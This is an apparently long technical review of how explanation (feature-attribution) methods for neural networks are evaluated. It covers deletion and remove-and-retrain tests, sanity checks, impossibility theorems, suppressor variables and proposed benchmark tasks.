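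More seriously, occlusion and the deletion test share the same errors. Suppose a network behaves strangely whenever "the" is missing, because it was never trained on sentences without articles. Occlusion gives "the" a high relevance, and the deletion test confirms it. In the subtraction task, occlusion put three quarters of the relevance on steps that don't affect the correct answer. A test that blanked those steps and measured the change in output would probably have ranked occlusion first.

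This confusion between lost information and unfamiliar input affects every method to some extent. Poerner and colleagues had objected to deletion tests for this reason, and Arras and colleagues concede in their chapter that deletion may leave a sentence partly ungrammatical.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the confusion can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to name the object had survived, so the drop came mainly from the images looking unfamiliar to the original network.

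They therefore proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a relevance map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the pixels with the highest relevance, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the method.

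This takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of explanation methods on three collections of photographs, at several levels of removal. They trained five networks on each of the 540 altered datasets, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

Gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than removing pixels at random or using a Sobel filter, which only marks edges in the image. All three methods had seemed to work when the network wasn't retrained. SmoothGrad didn't help. But VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the slopes before averaging them did far better than random removal on all three datasets. Squaring the slopes without averaging them brought only a small gain.

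Hooker and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the highest-ranked pixels and removing the rest. That test hardly separated the methods.

### What the retrained network can and cannot show

The retrained network is not the network that the method explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels very probably mattered to the original network too. To support their design, they tried it on artificial data with 16 features, generated as follows:

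$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

The label $y$ depends only on $z$, and $\mathbf{a}$ is zero except in the first four features, so only those four contain information about the label. The random disturbance $\eta$ affects all 16 features with different strengths $\mathbf{d}$, and $\boldsymbol\epsilon$ is a little extra noise. They fitted a linear model and removed features in the worst possible order, with the twelve uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the order were good. With retraining, it stayed level until they started removing the informative features. They count this as a success for ROAR.

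This result is a success only if the question is where the data holds information about the label. The disturbance $\eta$ is much larger than the signal, and the fitted model uses the twelve "uninformative" features to cancel it, like Kindermans's noise-cancelling detector. Removing one of these features harms the original model, which relied on it, but a retrained model learns to cancel the disturbance with the features that remain. The plain deletion test therefore gave the correct result for the original model, and a method that correctly reported that model's reliance on the twelve features would get a poor ROAR score. A loan applicant who has been refused wants an explanation of the model that refused her, rather than of one the lender could have trained without her debt figures.

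Redundant information causes a related difficulty, because accuracy may not drop until every part that carries the same information is removed. Hooker and colleagues measured accuracy at several levels of removal because they expect a sudden drop at some level to reveal such cases.

### Holes and blurry maps

Removing pixels can also add information. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. If a method marks exactly the pixels of a heron, removing them leaves a heron-shaped hole. If the retrained network recognizes the outline, an accurate method gets a bad score. The ROAD test that Domeniconi and colleagues built on was developed to reduce this leak of information.

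*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports a different bias. It compares two ways of removing pixels from photographs of birds without using any knowledge of the network. One removes scattered pixels at random, and the other removes one random rectangle of the same total area. The table shows the retrained networks' accuracy in percent.

| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
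|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.6 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| One rectangle | 65.9 | 43.8 | 28.2 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

The rectangle is an excellent explanation by ROAR's standard. Removing scattered pixels does little harm because neighbouring pixels look alike, while removing a rectangle can erase the whole head.

Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of real explanation methods before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet it lowered the average accuracy after retraining, and so improved the ROAR result, in 76 of 81 comparisons. A second kind of smoothing did so in 74. On the ROAD test, blurring improved the result in 78 comparisons and the second kind of smoothing in 76. Among the unblurred maps, smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the level of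 removal.

They also construct a case where a map with no information about the network scores higher than one with perfect information. An image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and its label is the colour of the first. An accurate method gives the highest rank to the pixel the network relies on. If that is the second pixel, ROAR removes it, but the label is still visible in the first, so the method scores badly. A rule that always ranks the first pixel highest gets a perfect score for every network.

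The blurring result is weaker evidence against ROAR than it seems. Blurring adds no information about the network, but if a method's scores for single pixels are noisy, their average over a neighbourhood may be a better guide to what the network used. In that case, the better ROAR score is deserved. This argument does not apply to the rectangle.

These results cast doubt on the winners of the original comparison. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. They couldn't explain the two methods' advantage, but part of it may be that compact maps do more damage regardless of what the network uses. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) provides a small independent check. Its method did slightly worse on ROAR than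 Grad-CAM, which produces smooth maps, and smoothing its own maps closed the gap.

Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps next to the ROAR scores. It would also help to replace random pixels with a harder comparison, such as a random map as smooth as the method's own.

### Scrambling the network

A weaker test is to check only whether an explanation depends on the network at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two versions of this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

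The first test replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares each new map with the original. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same can't show what the trained network learned. The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a network until it has memorized more than 95% of them. If a map of a CT scan looks the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map doesn't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

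Gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed clearly. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector.

For Gradient×Input and integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the maps kept their signs. With signs, the rank correlation between the old and new maps dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. With absolute values, it stayed high, and the bird in the picture was still recognizable. This happens because both methods multiply by the input. In an image of a handwritten digit, the background is zero, so the product is zero there, and the digit's shape appears in the map whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a sound explanation.

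This may also explain an odd result from the later study of bone age, in which Guided Backprop's maps came closest to the ideal map of the hospital tag. A tag has sharp edges, so a method that traces edges would mark it even if the network ignored it.

Two papers criticize the check. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on how one randomizes the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that it also depends on the images. In its version of the check, each image contained two objects, such as a digit and a geometric shape. One network learned to name the digit and another the shape. Gradient and Guided Backprop both highlighted the object that decided the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random network, so Guided Backprop passed this version of the check.

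The likely reason is that maps can't differ much when an image has one object on an empty background. A good map of a trained network shows the object, and so does a map that only traces edges. With two objects, the method has to highlight one over the other. This result doesn't fully vindicate Guided Backprop, which had also failed on ImageNet photographs, many with busy backgrounds. It shows that the method's maps can reflect the network on some images, but a user can't tell whether her images are among them.

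Passing this test proves even less than passing a test in arithmetic. A program that turned the network's weights into a meaningless pattern of dots would pass both versions of this test, because changing the weights would change the dots.

### Testing the measures themselves

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures of explanation quality, sorted the measures into 41 groups, and found no agreed standard for choosing among them. With so many measures available, a developer can probably find one that favours her method.

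Sarpong and Commey describe a study by Tomsett and colleagues which found that several popular measures of faithfulness correlate only weakly. A method that ranks first on one measure often ranks last on another, and some results depend heavily on undocumented settings. Sarpong and Commey advise using several different measures and reporting where they conflict. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), which covers methods that explain why a network is uncertain, likewise argues against using faithfulness measures as the only criterion.

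Using several measures doesn't help much if most of them are unreliable. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaQuantus, a tool for identifying the reliable ones. One can test a measure without knowing the correct relevance scores. A method's score should barely change when a tiny amount of noise leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, and it should fall sharply when random numbers replace the explanation. A measure that fails either check is unfit for ranking methods, and one that passes both may still be biased, as ROAR is towards compact maps. Song and colleagues also mention a 2025 framework by Bora and colleagues that estimates how inconsistent such measures are.

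Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods Without Ground Truth*, use the Shapley value as the correct answer for any network and any image. They object to testing on data with planted or irrelevant objects because doing so assumes that the network has learned to ignore what it should ignore. A method that correctly exposes a badly trained network would then get a lower score.

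An estimate of a pixel's Shapley value from a few samples is very noisy. Zhang and colleagues reduce the noise by averaging over the set $S$ of pixels that a method ranks highest. They compare the method's average score on $S$ with the average estimated Shapley value, after putting both on the same scale. If each estimate has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors are independent, the average has variance $\sigma^2/|S|$. With 100 pixels, the typical error is a tenth of that of a single estimate.

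The drawback is that errors within the set can cancel out. A method that doubles one pixel's score and removes another's may still have the right average. A method that measures sensitivity will also look biased, simply because sensitivity is different from the Shapley value. Zhang and colleagues point out that their measure doesn't automatically favour methods related to SHAP, since LRP showed clearly less bias than Deep-SHAP. They also count agreement with other methods in a method's favour, but the comparisons by Neely and colleagues give good reason not to.

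Measures are also harder to rely on once developers optimize explanations for them. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) proposes explanations optimized directly for deletion and for insertion, which starts from an altered image and restores pixels in order of relevance. The score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so areas of 0.8 and 0.2 give a score of 0.6. The paper uses two ways of altering pixels and measures how much the choice affects the scores, because an explanation could otherwise do well only with the alteration it was optimized for. This is a sensible precaution, but both versions are still removal tests. A high score for such a method shows that the optimization worked but, like occlusion's 100 on the film reviews, is not independent evidence that the explanation is faithful.

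### Choosing a method for climate maps

Until better measures exist, users can at least decide which properties their task requires and measure those. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *Finding the right XAI method*, did this for networks that estimate the decade from a map of one year's average temperatures worldwide. The maps came from 40 runs of a climate model covering 1920 to 2080. Labe and Barnes had earlier used LRP on the same task and found that the network relied on the North Atlantic, the Southern Ocean and Southeast Asia. Bommer and colleagues show that another method can highlight different regions, which could lead to a different scientific conclusion.

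They measured five properties:

- robustness: the explanation changes little when the input changes slightly.
- faithfulness: the explanation reflects what the network used.
- randomization: the explanation changes when someone scrambles the network or asks about another class.
- complexity: a few regions hold most of the relevance, so the map is easy to read.
- localization: the relevance falls in a region that the researchers specified in advance.

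For the simpler of their two networks, they used two measures per property, which gives some protection against the faults of any one measure. They compared every score with that of a map of random numbers. This makes the properties easier to compare, though even a poor explanation can score better than random numbers.

| Methods | Robustness | Faithfulness | Complexity | Randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
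| Integrated gradients, LRP, Gradient×Input | good | good | good | weaker |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad and two related methods | good | weaker | weaker | good |

No method was best at everything. The first group's weakness on randomization fits Adebayo and colleagues' finding that maps from Gradient×Input and integrated gradients keep the outline of the input when the network's weights are random. For the same reason, an unusually warm region on a temperature map could stand out in the explanation even if the network had learned nothing about it.

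A climate researcher who wants to know how much each region contributed to the estimate would choose a method from the first group. She should also apply the method to an untrained network, and distrust any region that stands out in the explanations of both networks. The methods in the second group show more directly where a little extra warming would change the estimate most. She would also have to repeat the measurements for her own network, because robustness, complexity and localization differed between the two networks that Bommer and colleagues trained, even though both learned the same task from the same maps.

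## Mathematical limits on explanation methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and integrated gradients can be no better than guessing at showing how a model reacts to small changes to a given input.

Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of baseline inputs, which is usually a single input for integrated gradients and the training data for SHAP. Completeness means the same as before, but with the baseline output averaged over $\mu$:

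$$\sum_j R_j = f(\mathbf{x}) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

A method is linear if it treats features separately whenever the model does. If $f(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, then $R_j$ must be the score $x_j$ would get if $f_j$ were the whole model. Integrated gradients have both properties, as does the common version of SHAP that fills in absent features without regard to the others. Gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME do not have both.

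The user has to decide between two possible behaviours of the model, for example whether the output rises or falls as the applicant's debt increases slightly. She sees only the relevance scores. Call her chance of being right when the output rises the specificity, and her chance of being right when it falls the sensitivity, each taken for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

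$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 + 0.5. The result applies to recourse (whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better outcome) and to spurious features (whether the output changes at all in response to, say, a watermark on an X-ray). It assumes that the model could be any of a rich set of functions, including piecewise linear functions with a few pieces, which ordinary ReLU networks can represent, and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.

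### Same relevance, opposite behaviour

One feature is enough to show the idea of the proof. Suppose its value is 2, the baseline is 0, and the user asks what happens between 1.5 and 2.5. Completeness then fixes the relevance at $f(2) - f(0)$. Here are three invented functions, each of which runs in a straight line from 0 to 1.5:

| Function | $f(0)$ | $f(x)$ between 1.5 and 2.5 | $f(2)$ | Relevance |
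|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | $x - 1$, rising | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | $3 - x$, falling | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | $x - 1$, rising | 1 | 0 |

A and B have the same relevance, so any rule for reading the score gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one of them. A and C behave identically near 2 but have different relevance. By changing $f(0)$, one can give a function any relevance score, whatever its local behaviour. For a model with several features, one can build such a function for each feature and add them up. By linearity, each feature keeps its score.

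The gradient distinguishes A from B because their slopes are 1 and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the changes to that feature are small enough. It can still mislead an applicant who would have to cut her debt by a quarter, because that change may be too large for the result to apply.

For a linear model, a reader can correct for the problem. In the loan example, SHAP gave two years in the current job a relevance of 0.4 towards refusal, although another year would lower the total. A reader who knows that the average is six years can divide 0.4 by the difference from the average, 2 − 6 = −4, to recover the correct weight, −0.1. The theorem means that no such correction is guaranteed to work for a neural network.

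### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is about the worst case, and a trained network may never resemble function B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculated how often the sign of the relevance is wrong on average. They used models of the form $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and concluded that the relevance and the slope have different signs in at least a quarter of cases.

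For example, let $n = 2$, and suppose the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.75. The relevance is then $0.25a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$, so the signs differ whenever $a$ lies between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. However, the proof relies on the baseline values averaging zero, a condition missing from the statement of the result. With a single baseline value of 0.87, which meets the stated conditions, the signs differ only about 1% of the time.

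They also trained ten networks on each of five tables and three image collections. For 20 examples per dataset, they varied one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all cases. Gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, no method clearly beat guessing.

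This poor result may be partly due to how the scores were interpreted. The recourse test treated a high score as a prediction that increasing the feature would raise the output. The job example shows that this prediction can be wrong even for a linear model if the feature's value is below the baseline. Integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, which no value can fall below. But people do interpret scores this simply. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

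Sarpong and Commey say the theorem shows that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is broader than what Bilodeau and colleagues prove. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the result to hold for the version of SHAP that fills in absent features with values that fit the features present, but they do not prove it. They also leave open whether training on real data excludes the troublesome functions.

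Limiting how steep the model can be isn't enough to overcome the limits on complete and linear methods, but smoothness can help Gradient. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that if the model could be any polynomial, knowing its value and slope at one point reveals nothing about how it labels other points, because whatever those labels are, some polynomial with that value and slope fits them. If the model's slope is bounded and changes smoothly, the explanation does narrow down how the model can behave.

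A user can also test a feature directly by changing it and rerunning the model, as the auditor did when she gave the loan application an average district. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a user can answer the question about spurious features with enough of these runs, provided there is a limit on how steeply the model's output changes. In their example, checking ten pixels together takes about 20,000 runs to detect at least 90% of the cases where they matter, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method works better for one suspected feature than for a whole image.

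### Why no method fits every range of changes

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a more general reason why methods disagree. They show that eight common methods all fit a linear function to the model, but over different variations of the input, which they call neighbourhoods:

| Method | Inputs over which it fits the linear function |
|---|---|
| Gradient | tiny changes to the features |
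| SmoothGrad, C-LIME | random noise added to the features |
| Gradient×Input | the whole input multiplied by a number just below 1 |
| Integrated gradients | the whole input multiplied by numbers from 0 to 1 |
| Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP | some features set to zero |

C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds noise instead of removing features. The methods also differ in whether the linear function has to match the model's outputs or its slopes. Grad-CAM, Guided Backprop and DeepLIFT don't fit this description.

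The function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat shows why the neighbourhood matters. At $x = 2$, Gradient fits a flat line, while integrated gradients effectively fits a line of slope ½ through zero.

| Change in $x$ | Actual change in output | Predicted by the flat line | Predicted by the line of slope ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| From 2 to 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

No straight line gets both changes right. Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem generalizes this. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of simple functions allowed as explanations and $\ell$ the error of one of them at a given input. The distance from the model to this set is

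$$d(f,\mathcal{G}) = \min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \max_{\mathbf{x}}\ \ell(f,g,\mathbf{x})$$

The distance $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ between a model $f$ and a class of simple functions $\mathcal{G}$ is the largest error that the best function in $\mathcal{G}$ makes anywhere. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its error is at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ in another. If the model is itself linear, the distance is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere.

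The proof finds an input where the explanation fails and builds a neighbourhood around it, but no user may care about that neighbourhood. The theorem also does not imply that all methods are equally good, because Gradient will do better than random scores on a question about tiny changes.

Han and colleagues propose choosing a method with a check they call model recovery. If the model is simple enough to serve as its own explanation, the method should return that model. Of the eight methods they consider, Gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights of a linear model with continuous inputs, while the other five return each weight multiplied by its input. They therefore recommend those three for continuous data, or integrated gradients and Gradient×Input without the final multiplication by the input. For features that are only present or absent, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion.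 For features with several discrete values, they consider none of the eight suitable and suggest designing a new method.

Blanking an input, or setting it to zero, can be misleading for continuous data. If the output is $\sin(\pi x)$ and $x = 1$, setting $x$ to zero does not change the output, although a small change in $x$ does.

But the check is biased toward one question. An applicant who asks how much her debt added to the total needs weight times value, which Gradient×Input gives. Weights also depend on the units. In the loan model, missed payments have the largest weight, 0.6, and debt as a percentage of income has a weight of only 0.05. If the lender recorded debt as a fraction of income, its weight would be 5, larger than the weight for missed payments. Anyone who follows this advice should first put the features on comparable scales.

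Han and colleagues' experiments also show that which method does best in a deletion test can depend on how the features are altered. They trained networks on life expectancy figures and home credit applications, changed the features that each method had ranked lowest, and counted a small change in the prediction as a success. When they set these features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and Gradient×Input did best. When they added random noise instead, using the same networks and explanations, SmoothGrad and Gradient did best.

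### An input that says nothing on its own

The choice of neighbourhood concerns only what the model does. A different difficulty arises when a user takes relevance as information about the world.

Suppose one microphone records a signal $z$, which is 1 or −1, together with traffic noise $d$. A second microphone records only the traffic:

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

This is the noise-cancelling setup that Kindermans and colleagues analysed. The best model is again $x_1 - x_2$, which recovers $z$ exactly. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable because it improves the prediction by removing noise but contains no information about $z$ on its own.

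The table shows what Gradient×Input assigns when $z = 1$.

| Traffic $d$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

In the last row, the only microphone that picked up the signal seems to count against the answer, while the one that recorded only traffic seems to be the reason for it. Occlusion, LRP without a stabilizer and integrated gradients with a zero baseline give the same scores, as does SHAP if the traffic averages zero. They all correctly report what each input added to the sum.

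Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, apply a different standard. A feature counts as important only if it has a statistical association with the target, so $x_2$ should get zero. They derived formulas for many methods on a version of this problem where the two inputs contain noise of different strengths, $s_1$ and $s_2$, with correlation $c$. The best weights then have the ratio

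$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

With $c = 0.9$ and noise three times as strong in the first input as in the second, the uninformative input gets a weight 2.7 times as large as the informative one. Gradient, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all generally give the uninformative input a nonzero score.

Deletion tests do not show that this is an error. If the traffic has a variance of 4, blanking $x_2$ raises the mean squared error from 0 to 4, and blanking $x_1$ raises it to 5. By this measure the two inputs are almost equally important, and a method that assigned $x_2$ zero relevance would score badly.

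Some methods do give $x_2$ zero. One takes the covariance of each input with the output, which here is $z$ and has no covariance with the traffic. These methods use the training data as well as the model, but using the data doesn't guarantee that $x_2$ gets zero. The version of SHAP that fills in absent features to fit those present still gives $x_2$ credit. In the last row of the table, with normally distributed traffic, it would give $x_1$ about 0.38 and $x_2$ about 0.62.

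That credit seems reasonable, because a reading of −1 on the first microphone alone suggests that $z$ is −1, and only the second reading corrects this. Wilming and colleagues' definition misses this kind of help because it treats each input separately.

### Relevant to the model or informative about the target

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model uses age to judge whether a patient's blood pressure is unusual. A doctor who sees a high score for age may wrongly conclude that age is related to the disease, or may know that it isn't and reject a sound model. Haufe and colleagues argue that a method that can give high scores to features with no statistical association with the disease is therefore unfit for finding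 new medical relationships or faults in a model.

They are right about medical relationships, but their argument goes too far when applied to faults in a model. An engineer who wants to know what happens when a clinic enters the wrong age needs a score that shows the model's dependence on age, which a score of zero would hide.

The relevance of $x_2$ also depends on which change the user imagines. If the traffic gets louder, both microphones pick it up and the output stays the same, but altering only the second recording changes the output, so a single relevance score for $x_2$ can't describe both cases.

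*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same problem in simulations, where LRP and SHAP were among the methods that failed to reject such inputs. It concedes that the size of the effect in practice is hard to estimate and may differ between fields. It recommends that users simulate realistic data from their own field.

### Suppressors in images

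*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the test to images and nonlinear tasks. Its images contain T-shaped and L-shaped Tetris blocks on noisy backgrounds of 64 × 64 pixels. In the first two tasks the shapes have fixed positions. One task adds them to the background, and the other multiplies them into it. In the third, the shapes' position and rotation vary from image to image. In the fourth, both shapes appear in every image, each either lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether one is lighter and the other darker.

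The backgrounds are independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing creates suppressors because a pixel just outside a shape then shares noise with one inside it, and a network can use the outer pixel to cancel that noise. The expected answer includes only the pixels of the shapes.

Clark and colleagues tested sixteen methods on three types of model, using only models with at least 80% accuracy. They report that popular methods were often not significantly better than random maps or edge detectors, and that the methods' maps differed greatly between types of model. One of their measures works like relevance mass accuracy, so it doesn't penalize a method if the network uses only part of a shape.

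This is strong evidence against reading a highlighted pixel as part of the shape, but weaker evidence that the methods misrepresent the networks, because a network may have used the outer pixels for good reason. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same images, along with brain scans containing artificial lesions, to test a way of reducing relevance outside the expected area. A method that succeeds on this test would be better at locating the shape or lesion, but it could also hide background pixels that the network needs.

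The fourth task shows a problem with Wilming and colleagues' definition. Each shape is light or dark equally often in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the class. Every pixel should therefore get zero importance under the definition, and its covariance with a perfect classifier's output would also be zero. Clark and colleagues still count the shapes as important, because they also accept features that determine the class by construction.

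That is sensible, but the statistics of a single pixel no longer distinguish the shapes from suppressors, because both are uninformative alone and useful in combination. Separating them requires knowing how the data were generated, which is seldom possible with real data. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear problems need a clearer definition of importance.

### What theory implies for tests

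Test designers must state their question before they can define a correct score. For the traffic microphone with $d = -2$, the correct score is 2 if the question is how much the input added to the output, and 0 if the question is whether the input alone carries any information about the signal. No method can pass both tests with a single score. An overall ranking that averages the two would mostly reflect how many tests of each kind it included.

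Methods can still be ranked on a single question. LRP-prop is meant to divide the output among the inputs, but it fails to do so for subtraction, and neither theorem shows that this failure is unavoidable.

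## What a shared evaluation suite would need to test

Researchers have tested explanation methods on sums, film reviews, cartoon birds and bank data, but they have rarely run the same methods on the same tests. An evaluation suite uses the same tasks, networks and scoring rules for every method, so that users can compare a new method directly with older ones. Several groups have built parts of such a suite.

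### Suites and software that already exist

*Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2022) collected measures of explanation quality in one software library. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) added fixed datasets, trained models and public leaderboards. *M4* (2023) applies one set of faithfulness measures to both images and text. Meta-Rank, the platform in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), ranks eight explanation methods for images. XAI-Units (Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of small tests.

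| Suite | Data supplied | Models supplied | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantus | none | none | more than 35, including faithfulness, robustness and complexity |
| OpenXAI | seven real tables, one artificial table | 16 neural networks and logistic regressions | 11, for faithfulness, stability and fairness |
| M4 | 5,000 ImageNet photographs, film reviews | convolutional networks and transformers | faithfulness only |
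| Meta-Rank | four image collections | six network designs | two deletion tests |
| XAI-Units | generators for seven kinds of table, two kinds of image and one kind of text | hand-built and small trained networks, a small Llama | mostly the error against expected scores |

Quantus has the most measures but no tasks, so each user loads her own data and network and chooses each measure's settings, such as the colour that replaces deleted pixels. Hedström and colleagues warn that these settings can change the outcome, and Meta-Rank's developers found that different settings can produce different rankings. Two papers can therefore both report a faithfulness score from Quantus but have measured different things.

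People use and maintain Quantus. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) added a new quality measure to it. In September 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *quantus*, a page of package statistics, showed a release about two months old and a modest 876 downloads in a month. Only one other package depended on Quantus. M4 seems less actively maintained. In *M4 XAI Benchmark*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) describe their code as a way to reproduce the paper's results, with a more general wrapper still planned.

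OpenXAI comes closer to a fixed suite, but its first release covers only tables. Its artificial table addresses a weakness of earlier ones. If a label depends only on columns A and B, but C closely follows A and D closely follows B, a network can use C and D and still be accurate. A test that counts only relevance on A and B as correct would then penalize a faithful explanation. Agarwal and colleagues therefore generate rows in well-separated clusters, with independent columns inside each cluster, and prove that any accurate model will follow the intended solution. However, this table can't test redundant evidence or noise cancelling, because both need columns that depend on each other.

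None of these suites has become the standard. Dembinsky and colleagues cite a 2023 survey that found 86 measures in 17 toolkits. In 2026, *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* still described evaluation as inconsistent across the literature, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues named standardized tests with known relevance as future work. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanations for models that combine several kinds of data, describes the variety of current practice as a barrier to standard measures.

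Missing features explain part of this, but the designers also disagree about what a correct score is, and merging the software would not settle that. *EXACT* (2024), which presents another platform, criticizes OpenXAI, Quantus and the earlier suite XAI-Bench for using measures that can reward a method for assigning relevance to noise-cancelling inputs. Such a reward is a fault only if the explanation is meant to show what each input reveals about the target, rather than what the model used.

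### Tasks for the suite

The table proposes a minimal task for each property a suite should cover. Unless stated otherwise, the question is how much each input added to the output, with zero as the baseline.

| Property | Minimal task | Expected answer | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, size and order | $2a - b + 0.5c$, with $a=0.3$, $b=0.9$, $c=0.4$ | 0.6, −0.9 and 0.2 | ranking inputs by their weights or their values |
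| Long-range dependence | the first word decides the answer, then 10, 100 or 1,000 filler words follow | the same score for the first word at every length | relevance that fades with distance |
| Interaction | AND and XOR of two inputs | equal scores for both inputs | counting a joint effect twice, or missing it |
| Redundant evidence | OR of two inputs, both true | half the output each | giving both inputs zero |
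| Noise cancelling | signal plus noise in one input, the same noise in the other | one answer per question | answering a different question from the one stated |
| Planted shortcut | an artificial word decides the label | almost all relevance on that word | hiding the cue |
| No evidence | a text of filler words only | every score near zero | always highlighting something |

In the first task, the correct order of the inputs by size of contribution is $b$, $a$, $c$. Ranking them by weight gives $a$, $b$, $c$, and ranking them by value gives $b$, $c$, $a$, so a method that copies either ranking gets the order wrong.

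The long-range task should measure the first word's share of the relevance as well as its rank. If the first word gets a score of 1 and each of 1,000 filler words gets 0.001, the first word still ranks first, but half the relevance goes to filler. The network must also be equally accurate at every length, or a falling score may only show that the network has not retained the word.

AND, OR and XOR need more care because common methods disagree on them even when the methods work as intended. The next table covers the case where both inputs are 1. The network computes AND as $\max(0, x_1+x_2-1)$, OR as $\min(1, x_1+x_2)$, and XOR as $x_1+x_2$ minus twice the AND.

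| Task | Output | Occlusion | Gradient×Input | Integrated gradients and Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| OR | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| XOR | 0 | −1 and −1 | −1 and −1 | 0 and 0 |

Occlusion correctly shows that AND needs both inputs and that OR needs neither one in particular. But its scores don't divide up the output, which this test requires. A second, separately named test should test whether a method identifies which inputs would change the answer if removed alone, which occlusion would do correctly and the Shapley value would not.

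For XOR, zero is a poor baseline. The output is 0 for both the input pair being explained and the baseline, so the Shapley value has no difference to divide and gives each input a score of 0, as if the network had ignored it. A better baseline is the average over all four possible input pairs, where the output is ½. Knowing one input leaves the expected output at ½, and knowing both lowers it to 0, so each input gets a score of −¼.

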